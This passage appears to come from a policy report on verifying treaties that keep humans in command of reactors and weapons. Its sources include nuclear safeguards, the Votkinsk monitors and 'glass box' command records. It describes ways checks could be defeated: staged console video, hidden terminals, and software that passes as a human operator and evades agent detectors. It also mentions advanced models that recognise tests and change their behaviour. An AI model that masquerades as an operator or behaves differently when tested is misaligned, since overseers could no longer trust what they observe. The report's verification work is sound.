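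Interviews would need explicit permission too. Since state officials may be listening, asking an operator about facts is safer than asking about compliance. The inspector could ask each of the five operators separately which alarm sounded at 1.15 a.m. and what they did about it, then compare their answers with the locked record. People who had worked the whole shift would probably remember, while a crew that had arrived 20 minutes earlier would have had to learn the night's events from the log. Honest people also forget things, so one wrong answer would mean little.

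She could also look for traces of a hurried arrival, the nearest equivalent to uranium particles. Five warm car engines in the car park in the middle of a shift would be suspicious, though unlike the particles, the warmth would be gone in an hour or two.

Under a treaty modelled on nuclear safeguards, an inspector could not order a test. The model safeguards agreement forbids inspectors to operate a plant or direct its staff, and lets them only make requests. That rule is sensible for a nuclear reactor, but under the new treaty it would let the operator decline when an inspector asked to see the crew take over from the advisory software. The treaty would therefore have to specify in advance which demonstrations the plant must provide and when it could postpone them for safety.

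Managed access would suit control rooms fairly well. Staff could cover the screens showing secrets and leave the people and the controls in view. In a weapons plant, the inspector might have to look through a window from a fixed spot. She could still count the crew and compare their faces with the list, but she could not check that the displays were live. One uncovered gauge that she could compare with an outside measurement would restore some of that evidence. A plant that refused even this might offer to carry a sealed camera into the room while she waited outside. She would then have to prove where the camera had been, a problem that Gordon and colleagues identified at Portsmouth.

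For this purpose, the most valuable right in the Additional Protocol is access to any place on the site. The host state would have to declare every building, and the inspector could ask to see one beside the plant that the state had described as a training centre. She would look for consoles showing live plant data, cables leading to the control system, and desks in use at night. Locked doors could delay her, since outside companies control some buildings on large nuclear sites and the operator may not have ready access, according to the practice guide. The plant should therefore have to keep a key to every room.

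However, the state draws the boundary of the site, and a remote control room could be outside it, across the road or at the other end of the country. The inspectorate could borrow the rule that lets the IAEA ask about places that may be functionally related to a site, and then visit them to resolve a question. But it would first need a reason to suspect a particular address, such as an unexplained data cable.

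Even then, 24 hours' notice would usually be too long. Uranium particles remained at Varamin after Iran had tried to clean the site. But a remote terminal may be a single laptop, which someone can carry out of the building in a minute without leaving traces for an inspector to sample.

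## Proving that a person gave the command: the proposal for remotely operated weapons

An inspector may never find a hidden terminal, but its commands have to reach a breaker or a valve, where equipment could record them. The inspectorate could then ask the host state to show that a person had given each command. The closest existing design for such a check between states comes from arms control. Mark Gubrud, then at Princeton University, and Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the Technical University of Dortmund, published it in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of specialists who want limits on military robots. Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024) restates the idea with some additions.

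The proposed treaty would ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. It would still allow remotely operated weapons, such as armed drones that a person controls from a distant console.

### Why inspecting the software would not work

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be fairly easy to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and missile mountings. Altmann would have preferred that rule, but about 40 countries already own armed drones, and he does not expect those countries to give them up soon. If a treaty banned only autonomous attack, a legal drone and an illegal one could differ only in their software.

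Inspectors could in principle read the software, but armed forces would almost certainly refuse to let them. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014), Gubrud added that even clearly written code is hard to interpret, and that a state could deliberately obscure its code. A program also emits nothing that an outsider can measure. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts this with a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not another with the same first stage, where inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted.

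The most serious difficulty is that even if inspectors read all of a weapon's software and found no autonomous mode, the state could load a different version after they left. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed requiring the state to show, after each attack, that a person had ordered it, rather than trying to prove that the weapon could not attack by itself.

The proposal would exempt some defences against incoming missiles, where people are too slow to respond. A requirement for human operators at critical facilities would similarly leave emergency shutdown to machines.

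### What the state would record

For each attack, the state would keep a record of the moments up to and including the command to fire. According to Gubrud and Altmann, it could contain:

- the video and other data that the operator saw
- a video of the console, with the operator's hands on the controls
- the commands that the console received
- codes that identify the operator and the commander responsible

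The codes could be stored in physical keys, which the operator and the commander would have to keep with them. The weapon would not work without the keys.

The state would keep the record, because it contains military secrets. To make later changes detectable, a device at the console would store a hash, a short code computed from the record. A typical hash function turns a file of any length into 256 ones and zeros. If someone alters a single bit of the video, the function gives a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the video from the hash.

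Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its design is open for anyone to examine. It would store each hash with the time of the command. Inspectors would collect these entries on regular visits and check that the box was working and properly installed. Altmann later suggested that inspectors could download the entries remotely if they wanted them more often.

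A second glass box, on the weapon, would detect a missile launch or the firing of a gun. It would store the time and a hash of the weapon's own data. Immediately after the attack, the console would send its entry to the weapon, and the second box would store a copy. That copy would show that the weapon had been in contact with that console.

This does not work for a drone that destroys itself when it attacks, because the attack destroys the second box too. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute both hashes. Both entries would then come from one place that the state controls, so they would be much weaker evidence than entries from separate boxes.

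### One attack, second by second

In this invented example, an operator fires one missile from a drone:

| Time | What happens | What the glass boxes store |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The operator selects a target | Nothing yet |
| 14:02:31 | She gives the command to fire | Console: hash of the record, 14:02:31 |
| 14:02:33 | The missile leaves the drone | Drone: hash of its own data, 14:02:33 |
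| 14:02:34 | The console's entry reaches the drone | Drone: a copy of that entry |

Inspectors collect the entries three weeks later. After eight months the inspectorate asks for the full record, computes its hash and compares it with the stored hash. If they match, the record has not changed since the attack.

If the original video showed an empty chair and the state later replaced it with footage of the operator, the hashes would not match. The state could instead claim to have lost the record. The hash could not recover it, but would prove that it had existed. If the state had also wiped the entry from the console's box before the inspectors came, the copy on the drone would reveal the deletion.

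If the drone had fired by itself, its box would show a launch at 14:02:33 and no entry from any console. The box could show the same thing if the enemy jammed the radio link just after a launch that a person had commanded, so inspectors would look for the missing entry at the console. If an operator pressed the button at 14:02:40 to make it look as if a person had commanded the launch, the entry would be dated seven seconds after the launch. The clocks must be accurate, because with only two seconds between command and launch, a clock that was three seconds out could make a legal attack look illegal.

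Altmann expects the inspectorate to wait months, but probably not much more than a year, before asking for a record, so that its contents no longer matter to the fighting. The inspectorate could choose attacks at random or ask about one that looked suspicious. The state would have to commit to its account of every attack before it knew which ones the inspectorate would ask about.

### Judging by speed, numbers and wreckage

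The boxes would provide no information about a weapon that a state had never registered. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, argues that investigators should infer autonomy from how weapons behave in combat and what they leave behind, which requires no help from the suspected state.

A weapon may be operating autonomously if it reacts much faster than a person could. The same is true of a swarm of hundreds of drones that adapts to events, because people could hardly coordinate so many at once. Drones can also follow preprogrammed routes, so the size of a swarm alone is weak evidence of autonomy. Investigators can take a crashed drone apart. If it has no means of receiving commands, it very probably operated autonomously. Kallenborn considers the lack of a chip designed for AI strong evidence against autonomy, but the presence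 of one does not show that the drone was autonomous.

Altmann admits that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and that the method will not deter every violation. A state could also make its drones pause for two seconds before firing, but they would lose some of their speed, which he thinks is probably the strongest reason to want autonomous weapons.

Altmann would use similar clues to decide which attacks to ask about. That seems the best use for them, since they can raise a suspicion about an unregistered weapon but rarely confirm it.

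These clues would be less useful for a power plant, which leaves no wreckage and has many automatic controls that may legally react within a fraction of a second. A fast response would be suspicious only for commands that the treaty reserved for people.

### Boxes at the console and the breaker

Gubrud and Altmann wrote only about weapons, so applying their scheme to the example control room is an inference. In the control room, the equipment that carries out a command would take the place of the weapon.

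Restarting a reactor is the easiest case. In many reactors, an automatic shutdown opens electrical breakers that supply the control-rod mechanism, and the rods drop into the core. Somebody has to close the breakers before the reactor can restart. One glass box at the console would store the hash and time of each restart command, and another at the breakers would store the time of each closing. If the breakers closed 15 times in a year but the console box recorded only 14 commands, the host state would have to explain the unmatched closing. A technician might have closed a breaker by hand during a test, so the plant should declare its tests in advance.

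Raising power requires more boxes because operators can do it in more than one way. They can withdraw the control rods or, in many reactors, open a valve that lets in water to dilute boron, a substance in the coolant that absorbs neutrons. If only the rods had a box, software could still raise power by opening the valve.

Like shared sensors, the boxes must bypass the plant's computers, where software could generate a false operator command. One box should be wired directly to the operator's switch and the other to the breaker, with seals on both connections.

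This scheme is in some ways easier to apply in a plant than on a battlefield. The equipment stays in place and survives the command, so inspectors can return to check it. The inspectorate could also ask for a record the next day, because no enemy is waiting to exploit it.

The scheme would also require less filming than a permanent camera. If the crew gave 600 listed commands a year and the plant kept three minutes of video for each, the video would total 30 hours, or about 0.3 per cent of the year. But a night without listed commands would produce no record, so the scheme could not show that the crew had been there.

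If the plant left out the video altogether, someone who stole the hashes could work out the records from them, which is not true of drone records. A written record might contain only the fact that operator 14 restarted reactor 2 at 02:10. With 25 operators, two reactors, three commands and 525,600 minutes in a year, there are about 79 million possible records. The thief could compute the hash of every one within minutes and see which ones matched. The plant could prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before computing the hash.

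The inspectorate would not need to see every record. If the host state had later altered 12 of the 600, inspectors who chose 50 at random would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one altered record. They would need about 130 for a 95 per cent chance.

### A matching hash on a false record

A matching hash proves that the record has not changed since the box stored the hash but, as with signed sensor data, not that the record was true to begin with. The host state owns the cameras, the console and the keys, so it could stage the scene in front of the camera or let one operator use another's key. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and claim only that their scheme would produce evidence that is hard to forge.

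The time stamp makes forgery harder. A state that broke the rule on impulse could not produce a convincing video afterwards, because the hash of the real one would already be in the box. It would need a false video ready when the command was given, with screen readings that matched what the plant was doing at that minute. The scheme is therefore good at exposing a cover-up but much weaker against a deception planned in advance. Because it works only after the fact, it also could not stop a sudden takeover by software.

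### Software that passes for an operator

A planned deception might use software that imitates a person at the console. Website owners face a similar problem when they want to know whether a visitor is a person or an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. Research on that problem gives some idea of how hard the imitation is to detect.

The results depend heavily on how the detector works. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,025 recorded sessions in which an AI agent used a web browser. Three detectors built to separate people from ordinary bots took between 30 and 39 per cent of these sessions for human, although another caught them all. Detectors trained to recognise agents as a separate category missed none, even when the software replayed mouse movements recorded from real people. These detectors recognised how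 the agent controlled the browser, not how it reasoned. The agent used an automation program, which does not produce the stream of signals that a physical mouse does.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven AI agents with 56 students who booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test website. Some agents pasted text all at once, and others typed with only a few thousandths of a second between keys. The students typed more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. A detector trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movements made almost no mistakes, while a commercial service recognised only one of the seven agents. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people.

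These results are encouraging for websites but less so for a control room. The seven agents were ordinary products whose makers had no particular reason to disguise them. A host state would have a strong reason to disguise an agent, and it controls the console as well as the software. A website can also record minutes of typing and scrolling, whereas a reactor operator may give a listed command with one turn of a switch, which leaves very little behaviour to analyse.

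A host state could also avoid the problem by hiring someone to do whatever the software recommends. Every detector would then correctly register a human operator.

### People who approve without checking

Gubrud and Altmann's record supports the claim of judgement least of the four claims in an operator requirement, though they saw the problem. An American military directive of 2012 required a human operator to "select" targets but did not make clear what selecting involved. They asked whether the operator could just say "Go" if the system showed only one target. They wanted the treaty to require that commanders have enough information to decide without relying on the machine's assessment. At a US congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn gave a similar warning about AI that recommends targets. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control,"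 she said, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a 2008 experiment that resembles control-room work. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. Software diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, which the students then carried out themselves. All of them had heard that the software could fail. It misdiagnosed the last of 14 faults, and 74 per cent of the 23 students whose results counted ordered the wrong repair.

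Most of those who made the mistake had not looked at all the readings they needed to check the diagnosis, but a fifth had looked at every one and still followed the bad advice. The share who accept a wrong diagnosis varies widely. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a similar experiment in which it was only 21 per cent.

Manzey and colleagues also compared software that only diagnosed a fault, software that recommended repairs as well, and software that did everything once the operator confirmed. Automation bias appeared with all three. The video of hands on the controls could therefore show a person who carried out each step without checking whether it was right.

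Repetition may make people less careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid participants who used the company's AI programming tool, which asked for permission before running commands. Anthropic replaced the command in one request with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6 per cent of the participants refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

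The participants were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic checks the default. Its data on ordinary users are less bleak. Users reject only 3 per cent of requests to run a command, but most of those requests are probably harmless, and they reject 39 per cent of the plans that the tool proposes. People may pay more attention to a few important decisions than to hundreds of small ones, which is a good reason to keep the list of reserved commands short.

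The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra work.

Professionals may do better. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while several of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in their judgements. Licensed reactor operators are experts with a great deal at stake, so 74 per cent is probably too high for them. But the students used the software for less than two hours after their training, whereas a crew might use it for years and hardly ever see it fail.

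The question will matter more as plants automate more work. *AutoGraph* (2025) proposes software to help carry out procedures in digital nuclear control rooms, and notes that advanced controls can obscure what a system is doing and make decisions harder for operators.

### What the record could still reveal about judgement

The record could at least expose some cases of nominal approval, because it includes what the operator saw. If the screen showed only a recommendation and a button, an inspector could establish from a single genuine record that the operator had no basis for her own decision.

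It could also show what the operator had looked up. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the students had to click on a reading to see it, and the software logged every click. On the first nine faults, the students who later caught the false diagnosis had checked an average of 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent for those who missed it. If a control room logged clicks in the same way, an inspector could see whether a crew usually checked the software's advice. But many control rooms display the main readings all the time, so a click log can't show whether anyone has read them. A host state could also train its crew to open every screen before pressing the button.

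A record that appears to show careful checking would therefore be weak evidence that the crew made the decision, but a record that shows no checking would be fairly strong evidence that they did not.

### How much of the scheme exists

Much of the technology is already in use. Altmann points out that armed forces record their remote attacks and that software for computing hashes is widely used. He expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons.

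In 2024, eleven years after the first paper, Altmann still listed developing and testing the glass boxes as future work, starting with simulations. He also wrote that researchers need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically. This is the most important gap, because the scheme's value depends on how well it performs against a government trying to defeat it. A team could begin in a training simulator for reactor operators, with one group playing the host state and trying to get a software command past both boxes.

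There is also no treaty for the scheme to verify. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that they had not decided whether it would be legally binding. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

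## What rival powers have accepted, and what is proposed for AI

A requirement for human operators would matter most between nuclear-armed rivals. They have the strongest military reasons to automate and the most to fear from a rival automating in secret, but they let the IAEA see very little.

### Safeguards by invitation

The NPT does not oblige its five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. During the treaty negotiations, countries such as West Germany and Japan objected that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not those of their competitors. In December 1967 the United States and Britain responded by offering to open their own civilian plants to inspection. All five states eventually concluded voluntary-offer agreements with the IAEA. China's was the last to take effect, in 1989.

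Under these agreements, the state lists facilities and the IAEA may choose which of them to inspect. The state leaves military sites off the list, and it can later remove a facility or take material out of safeguards. According to a summary by JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency, the IAEA selected ten facilities across the five countries in 2024, the same number as in 2023. That is less than 1 per cent of the facilities and other locations where its inspectors worked in 2024.

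The agency has little reason to choose more, because inspectors' time is scarce and a government that already has bombs does not need to divert plutonium from a power station. Even for the ten, the agency concluded only that the material had remained in peaceful activities or that the state had withdrawn it as the agreement allows.

Suppose a nuclear power made the same kind of offer for staffing. It might list 200 control rooms and let the inspectorate choose ten. If the state wanted to send a crew home, it could first take that room off the list. The inspectorate would then report that each of the ten had either kept its crew or left the scheme. Nobody would learn anything about the weapons plants. The offer might still be useful as a trial, because inspectors could practise in working control rooms and learn which sensors fail, at little risk to the host.

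### Living at the gate of a missile plant

*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes the IAEA's work from arms control. The IAEA checks that states' civilian nuclear programmes really are civilian, while the parties to an arms control treaty check each other. Writers on AI often conflate the two, but the difference matters here because the governments that kept the IAEA out of their weapons plants once let each other's monitors live outside those plants.

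The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by mid-1991. A plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 km east of Moscow, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which was legal. The first stages of the two missiles looked the same from outside, so the Soviet Union could have kept making SS-20s and shipped them out as SS-25s.

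The treaty therefore let up to 30 Americans monitor the Votkinsk plant continuously for up to 13 years, starting in July 1988. The United States had no plant with the same problem, but the Soviet Union got equal rights at a factory in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The Soviets probably learned less at Magna than the Americans did at Votkinsk, but their access made the arrangement reciprocal, which was politically important.

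The monitors watched the exits day and night and patrolled the perimeter, but they were not allowed to enter the production buildings. They could inspect any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage. At Votkinsk, they could also have up to eight missile canisters of their choice opened each year. To check the others, the Americans installed CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that could show enough of the missile inside its canister to tell the two types apart.

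CargoScan caused the most serious dispute. In March 1990, before the two sides had settled how to operate it, the Soviet authorities sent three missiles out of the plant unscanned, over the monitors' protests. The two sides agreed on procedures soon afterwards. Because Americans were at the gate, the United States knew at once how many missiles had left and could object to each one. A visiting inspector might have learned of them months later or not at all.

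At full strength, the monitoring took 60 people to watch the exits of the two plants. That is more than a fifth of the number of inspectors the IAEA has today.

The right to monitor under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under another treaty, START, until it expired in December 2009. Its successor did not provide for resident monitors. In August 2019 the United States left the INF Treaty, accusing Russia of fielding a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. A different manufacturer made that missile, so monitors still at Votkinsk would probably have missed it. Monitors at a plant's gate can verify what a state declares about that plant, but not whether the state has declared every plant.

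### Counting operators at a gate

The INF monitors looked for missiles, so using resident monitors to check staffing is an inference from that precedent. The method suits staffing in one respect, which is that inspectors can count people walking through a gate even though they cannot measure hours of work directly.

Monitors at the gate of the illustrative plant could check everyone who enters or leaves against the declared list of 25 operators. If fewer than five of those operators are on the site, the control room cannot have a full crew, and the host state has broken the rule. If five or more are on the site, the count cannot prove compliance, because they may not be at the controls. Gate monitoring would expose a crew that stayed at home on call, whereas short-notice visits would do so only if an inspector happened to come at the time.

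Resident monitors could also make surprise visits much more often. Inspectors need about 90 random visits to be fairly sure of catching a plant that leaves 36 shifts a year unstaffed. A monitor who lived nearby and walked to the control room at one random hour each day would make that many in three months. The host state would have to grant her more access than the Soviet Union granted the Americans at Votkinsk, because she would need to go inside the plant.

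A team of ten could staff two posts at the gate around the clock and spare someone for the daily visit. At ten per plant, twenty plants on each side would need 400 monitors, more than the IAEA has inspectors. Two rival powers could afford that if each paid for its own monitors, but an international agency with a fixed budget probably could not.

The comparison with Votkinsk fails for commands because a command can reach a reactor through a cable that the monitors never see, whereas a missile has to leave the factory before anyone can deploy it. To judge who was in command, the monitors would still need records from the console and the breakers.

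The monitors would also be citizens of a rival power, living beside a power station. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that access that reassures a rival can also show it where to strike in a war. A monitor who knows the shift pattern knows when the plant has the fewest people to respond to an attack. Iran has made a similar complaint about IAEA inspectors. A rival would learn less from monitors at the gate than from cameras over the consoles, which is one reason a government might accept the monitors first.

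Governments may also disagree about how much inspection is enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical findings, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. If a control room were unstaffed for 10 per cent of its shifts, three surprise visits a year would have a 27 per cent chance of finding it empty at least once, and seven would have a 52 per cent chance. The difference is worth bargaining over, but even seven visits would miss the violation in almost half of all years.

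### Checking chips instead of crews

Researchers have begun to design similar agreements for AI, mostly about the computers that train and run it. The most detailed design is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews. It deals with rules on activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. An agreement might, for example, require developers, before deploying a model widely, to test whether it can help people build weapons of mass destruction.

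Their approach resembles the IAEA's in two ways. Inspectors would check that declared uses of the chips comply with the rules and, separately, that there are no undeclared uses, matching the safeguards distinction between correctness and completeness. Baker and colleagues also note that a state's refusal to cooperate could count as evidence of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation.

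They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work on its own:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of what they do, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers who may not be trustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
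| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total computing, which should match the declared work | Checking the declared work probably needs a separate set of trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a confidential channel | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what employees tell them | Accomplices may lie well |
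| National intelligence | Each state collects its own evidence | Other states cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress, while the three that rely on people could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation.

Part of the scheme is accounting for chip use. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors confirm that legal work used 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 are too few for a forbidden training run that needs 2 million. An error of 1 per cent in the total would be only 72,000 chip-hours, too small to hide the run.

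Accounting for chip use is much easier than accounting for plutonium. The forbidden run would use 28 per cent of the month's capacity, whereas the 8 kg of plutonium needed for a bomb is 0.1 per cent of what a large reprocessing plant handles in a year. It is also easier than accounting for a crew, because an inspector can meter the power chips draw but not an operator's attention. But seven such data centres would have 2.1 million unexplained chip-hours between them, enough for the forbidden run if they could work together.

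In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They examine how to locate AI chips, how to check that known chips are not training a large model, and how to confirm that one state's tests of another's model are genuine.

Their most useful point for a staffing treaty is that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. A chip could show its location by measuring how quickly it exchanges signals with servers around the world, but anyone who extracted its secret key could fake that location. Inspectors could instead visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they agreed to admit inspectors.

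Access could also help stop chips in different places from training a model together. Inspectors could confirm that each group of, say, 128 chips has fast connections within the group but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send users their answers but not to share the work of training. Counting chips does not show what they have computed. To confirm that, inspectors may need to repeat part of the work on computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

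Daley describes a similar agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare large training runs in advance, and a joint secretariat would compare the companies' records with lists of chips and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. The agreement would limit how much either country could surprise the other without limiting what either could build.

None of these proposals is designed to verify staffing. Baker and colleagues mention the loss of human control as one of AI's dangers, but they would look for it in models, data and code. Software that replaced a control-room crew might also run on a few ordinary computers, with far fewer chips than the thousands their proposal covers.

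The layers that rely on people would still be useful in a control room, because automating it creates witnesses. If the host state kept 25 operators at consoles that no longer controlled anything, all 25 would know. If each had a 5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year and decided independently, the chance of at least one report that year would be 72 per cent. If only five engineers knew about a hidden terminal, the chance would be 23 per cent. Both figures are probably too high for a police state, where everyone has the same reason to keep quiet. Operators who had lost their jobs to the software might be more willing to talk, especially if they had moved abroad.

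### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Several prominent people in AI, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have cited the IAEA as a model. The comparison is also popular among researchers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works because bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium and few countries can supply them. AI has no such ingredient. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken large numbers of them to China, other manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce how many chips a developer needs. AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology, and its value increases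 gradually, whereas even one crude bomb transforms a country's position.

Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, a specialist in nuclear policy, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026 that nuclear history can inspire AI policy but does not offer a template for it, according to Minval Politika's translation of their essay. Governments built nuclear weapons and still control them, whereas private companies build AI and develop it faster than governments can regulate it. Digi24's Romanian summary of the essay, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models.

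Panda and LaRoche also think that admirers of the nuclear regime give it too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland did so because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil did so after they became democracies. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built bombs anyway. They think luck also helped prevent nuclear war, notably during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

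Most of this is fair, but the essay gives Israeli air strikes too much credit when it says they destroyed Iraq's nuclear programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, yet Iraq went on to run the secret weapons effort that came to light in 1991. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so inspections did not fail there. North Korea joined, and the inspectors there did their job, but other governments could not or would not act on what they found. The same could happen with the findings of an inspectorate for control rooms.

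Others object that decisions about AI are made quickly and privately. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that individual executives decide when to release powerful models. She finds the nuclear comparison helpful only on this point, because giving one president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is also dangerous.

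Defenders of the comparison have reasonable answers to several of these objections. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that AI, like a bomb, needs finite physical inputs. Scher and Thiergart add that few companies make the chips, which makes the supply chain easier to monitor. This is a good answer for today's largest models, but it may not stay that way. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, but the computing needed for a given AI ability can fall. If better algorithms halved it every year, then after three years a training run just under the legal limit would produce a model that once needed eight times as much computing.

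Private ownership is a weaker objection. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder treats private ownership as a policy that governments can change, and notes that civilian nuclear technology already has an elaborate international regime. Private utilities own most of Japan's power reactors, and the IAEA inspects them because the Japanese government has accepted the obligation.

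Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Üzümcü's former organisation is in some ways a better precedent than the IAEA. It inspects private chemical plants, and its treaty gives nuclear-weapon states no exemption, so American, Russian and Chinese companies have all had to admit its inspectors.

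Panda still thinks nuclear experience offers useful guidance in some areas, including verification, but he warns that the main obstacles have been political rather than technical.

### Software and staffed buildings

The critics were writing about AI in general, and several of their objections lose force when the thing to inspect is a building with people in it. How far each one applies to a control room is an inference:

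| Objection | Limits on AI software | Operators in a control room |
|---|---|---|
| There is no countable material | Serious, because chips can be counted but copies of a model cannot | Partly answered, because rooms and people can be counted but past hours cannot be measured again |
| Private companies own it | Manageable if governments accept the obligation | Minor, because governments already license plants and operators |
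| The technology changes too fast | Serious, because a limit on computing loses its meaning | Minor for the room, which may last for decades, but serious for the software in it |
| It has too many uses | Serious | Minor, because the treaty would list particular facilities |
| The nuclear record is worse than it looks | Serious | Equally serious |

Horowitz and Kahn propose instead to govern AI through existing sector institutions, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. A staffing rule for reactors or grid control centres would fit that approach quite well. It would keep AI from taking over certain jobs at those facilities without trying to stop the spread of AI.

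Another objection concerns tests of the AI itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and other technologies. If a company keeps a simple program secret, a court or regulator can order it to disclose how it works. Disclosure fails with advanced models that recognise a test and change their behaviour, because even full access to the model may not reveal what it would do at other times. Rost presents this as a hypothesis from a small set of cases that he rated alone.

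An inspector can count five operators without understanding any AI system. She would face Rost's problem only if she had to decide whether the advisory software could take control of the plant. The parties could avoid some of that difficulty by making the software physically unable to give the listed commands, so that nobody would have to predict its behaviour.

### Talks in late 2026

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) recounts that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. This is the closest governments have come to an operator requirement. The agreement concerns two of the requirement's four claims, command and judgement, which are the hardest to check. It came with no inspections, and neither country has to show the other how its launch system works.

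The promise also leaves out Russia, which inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for ordering a retaliatory strike if an attack killed the country's leaders. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss the American-Chinese agreement as only a starting point. The programme covers why Russia might need an automated chain of command when the United States does not. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a reason to automate, and inspections cannot remove that reason.

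In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also called for a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that opposes arms control for AI, sees this as an attempt to create a rival to the American and British institutes that test advanced models. It also notes that the United States has publicly committed itself to winning an AI race. A government that expects to win has little reason to accept limits. Daley likewise says his own scheme would appeal to a country that feared falling behind but not to one that expected a lasting lead.

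The two-year talks on autonomous weapons are further along, though they may not produce binding rules. Nuclear arms control, meanwhile, has weakened. Inspections under New START, the last treaty that let Americans and Russians inspect each other's nuclear forces, stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Moscow and Washington now have no equivalent of the monitors they accepted in 1988. No public agreement between rival powers lets inspectors check who or what runs a control room.

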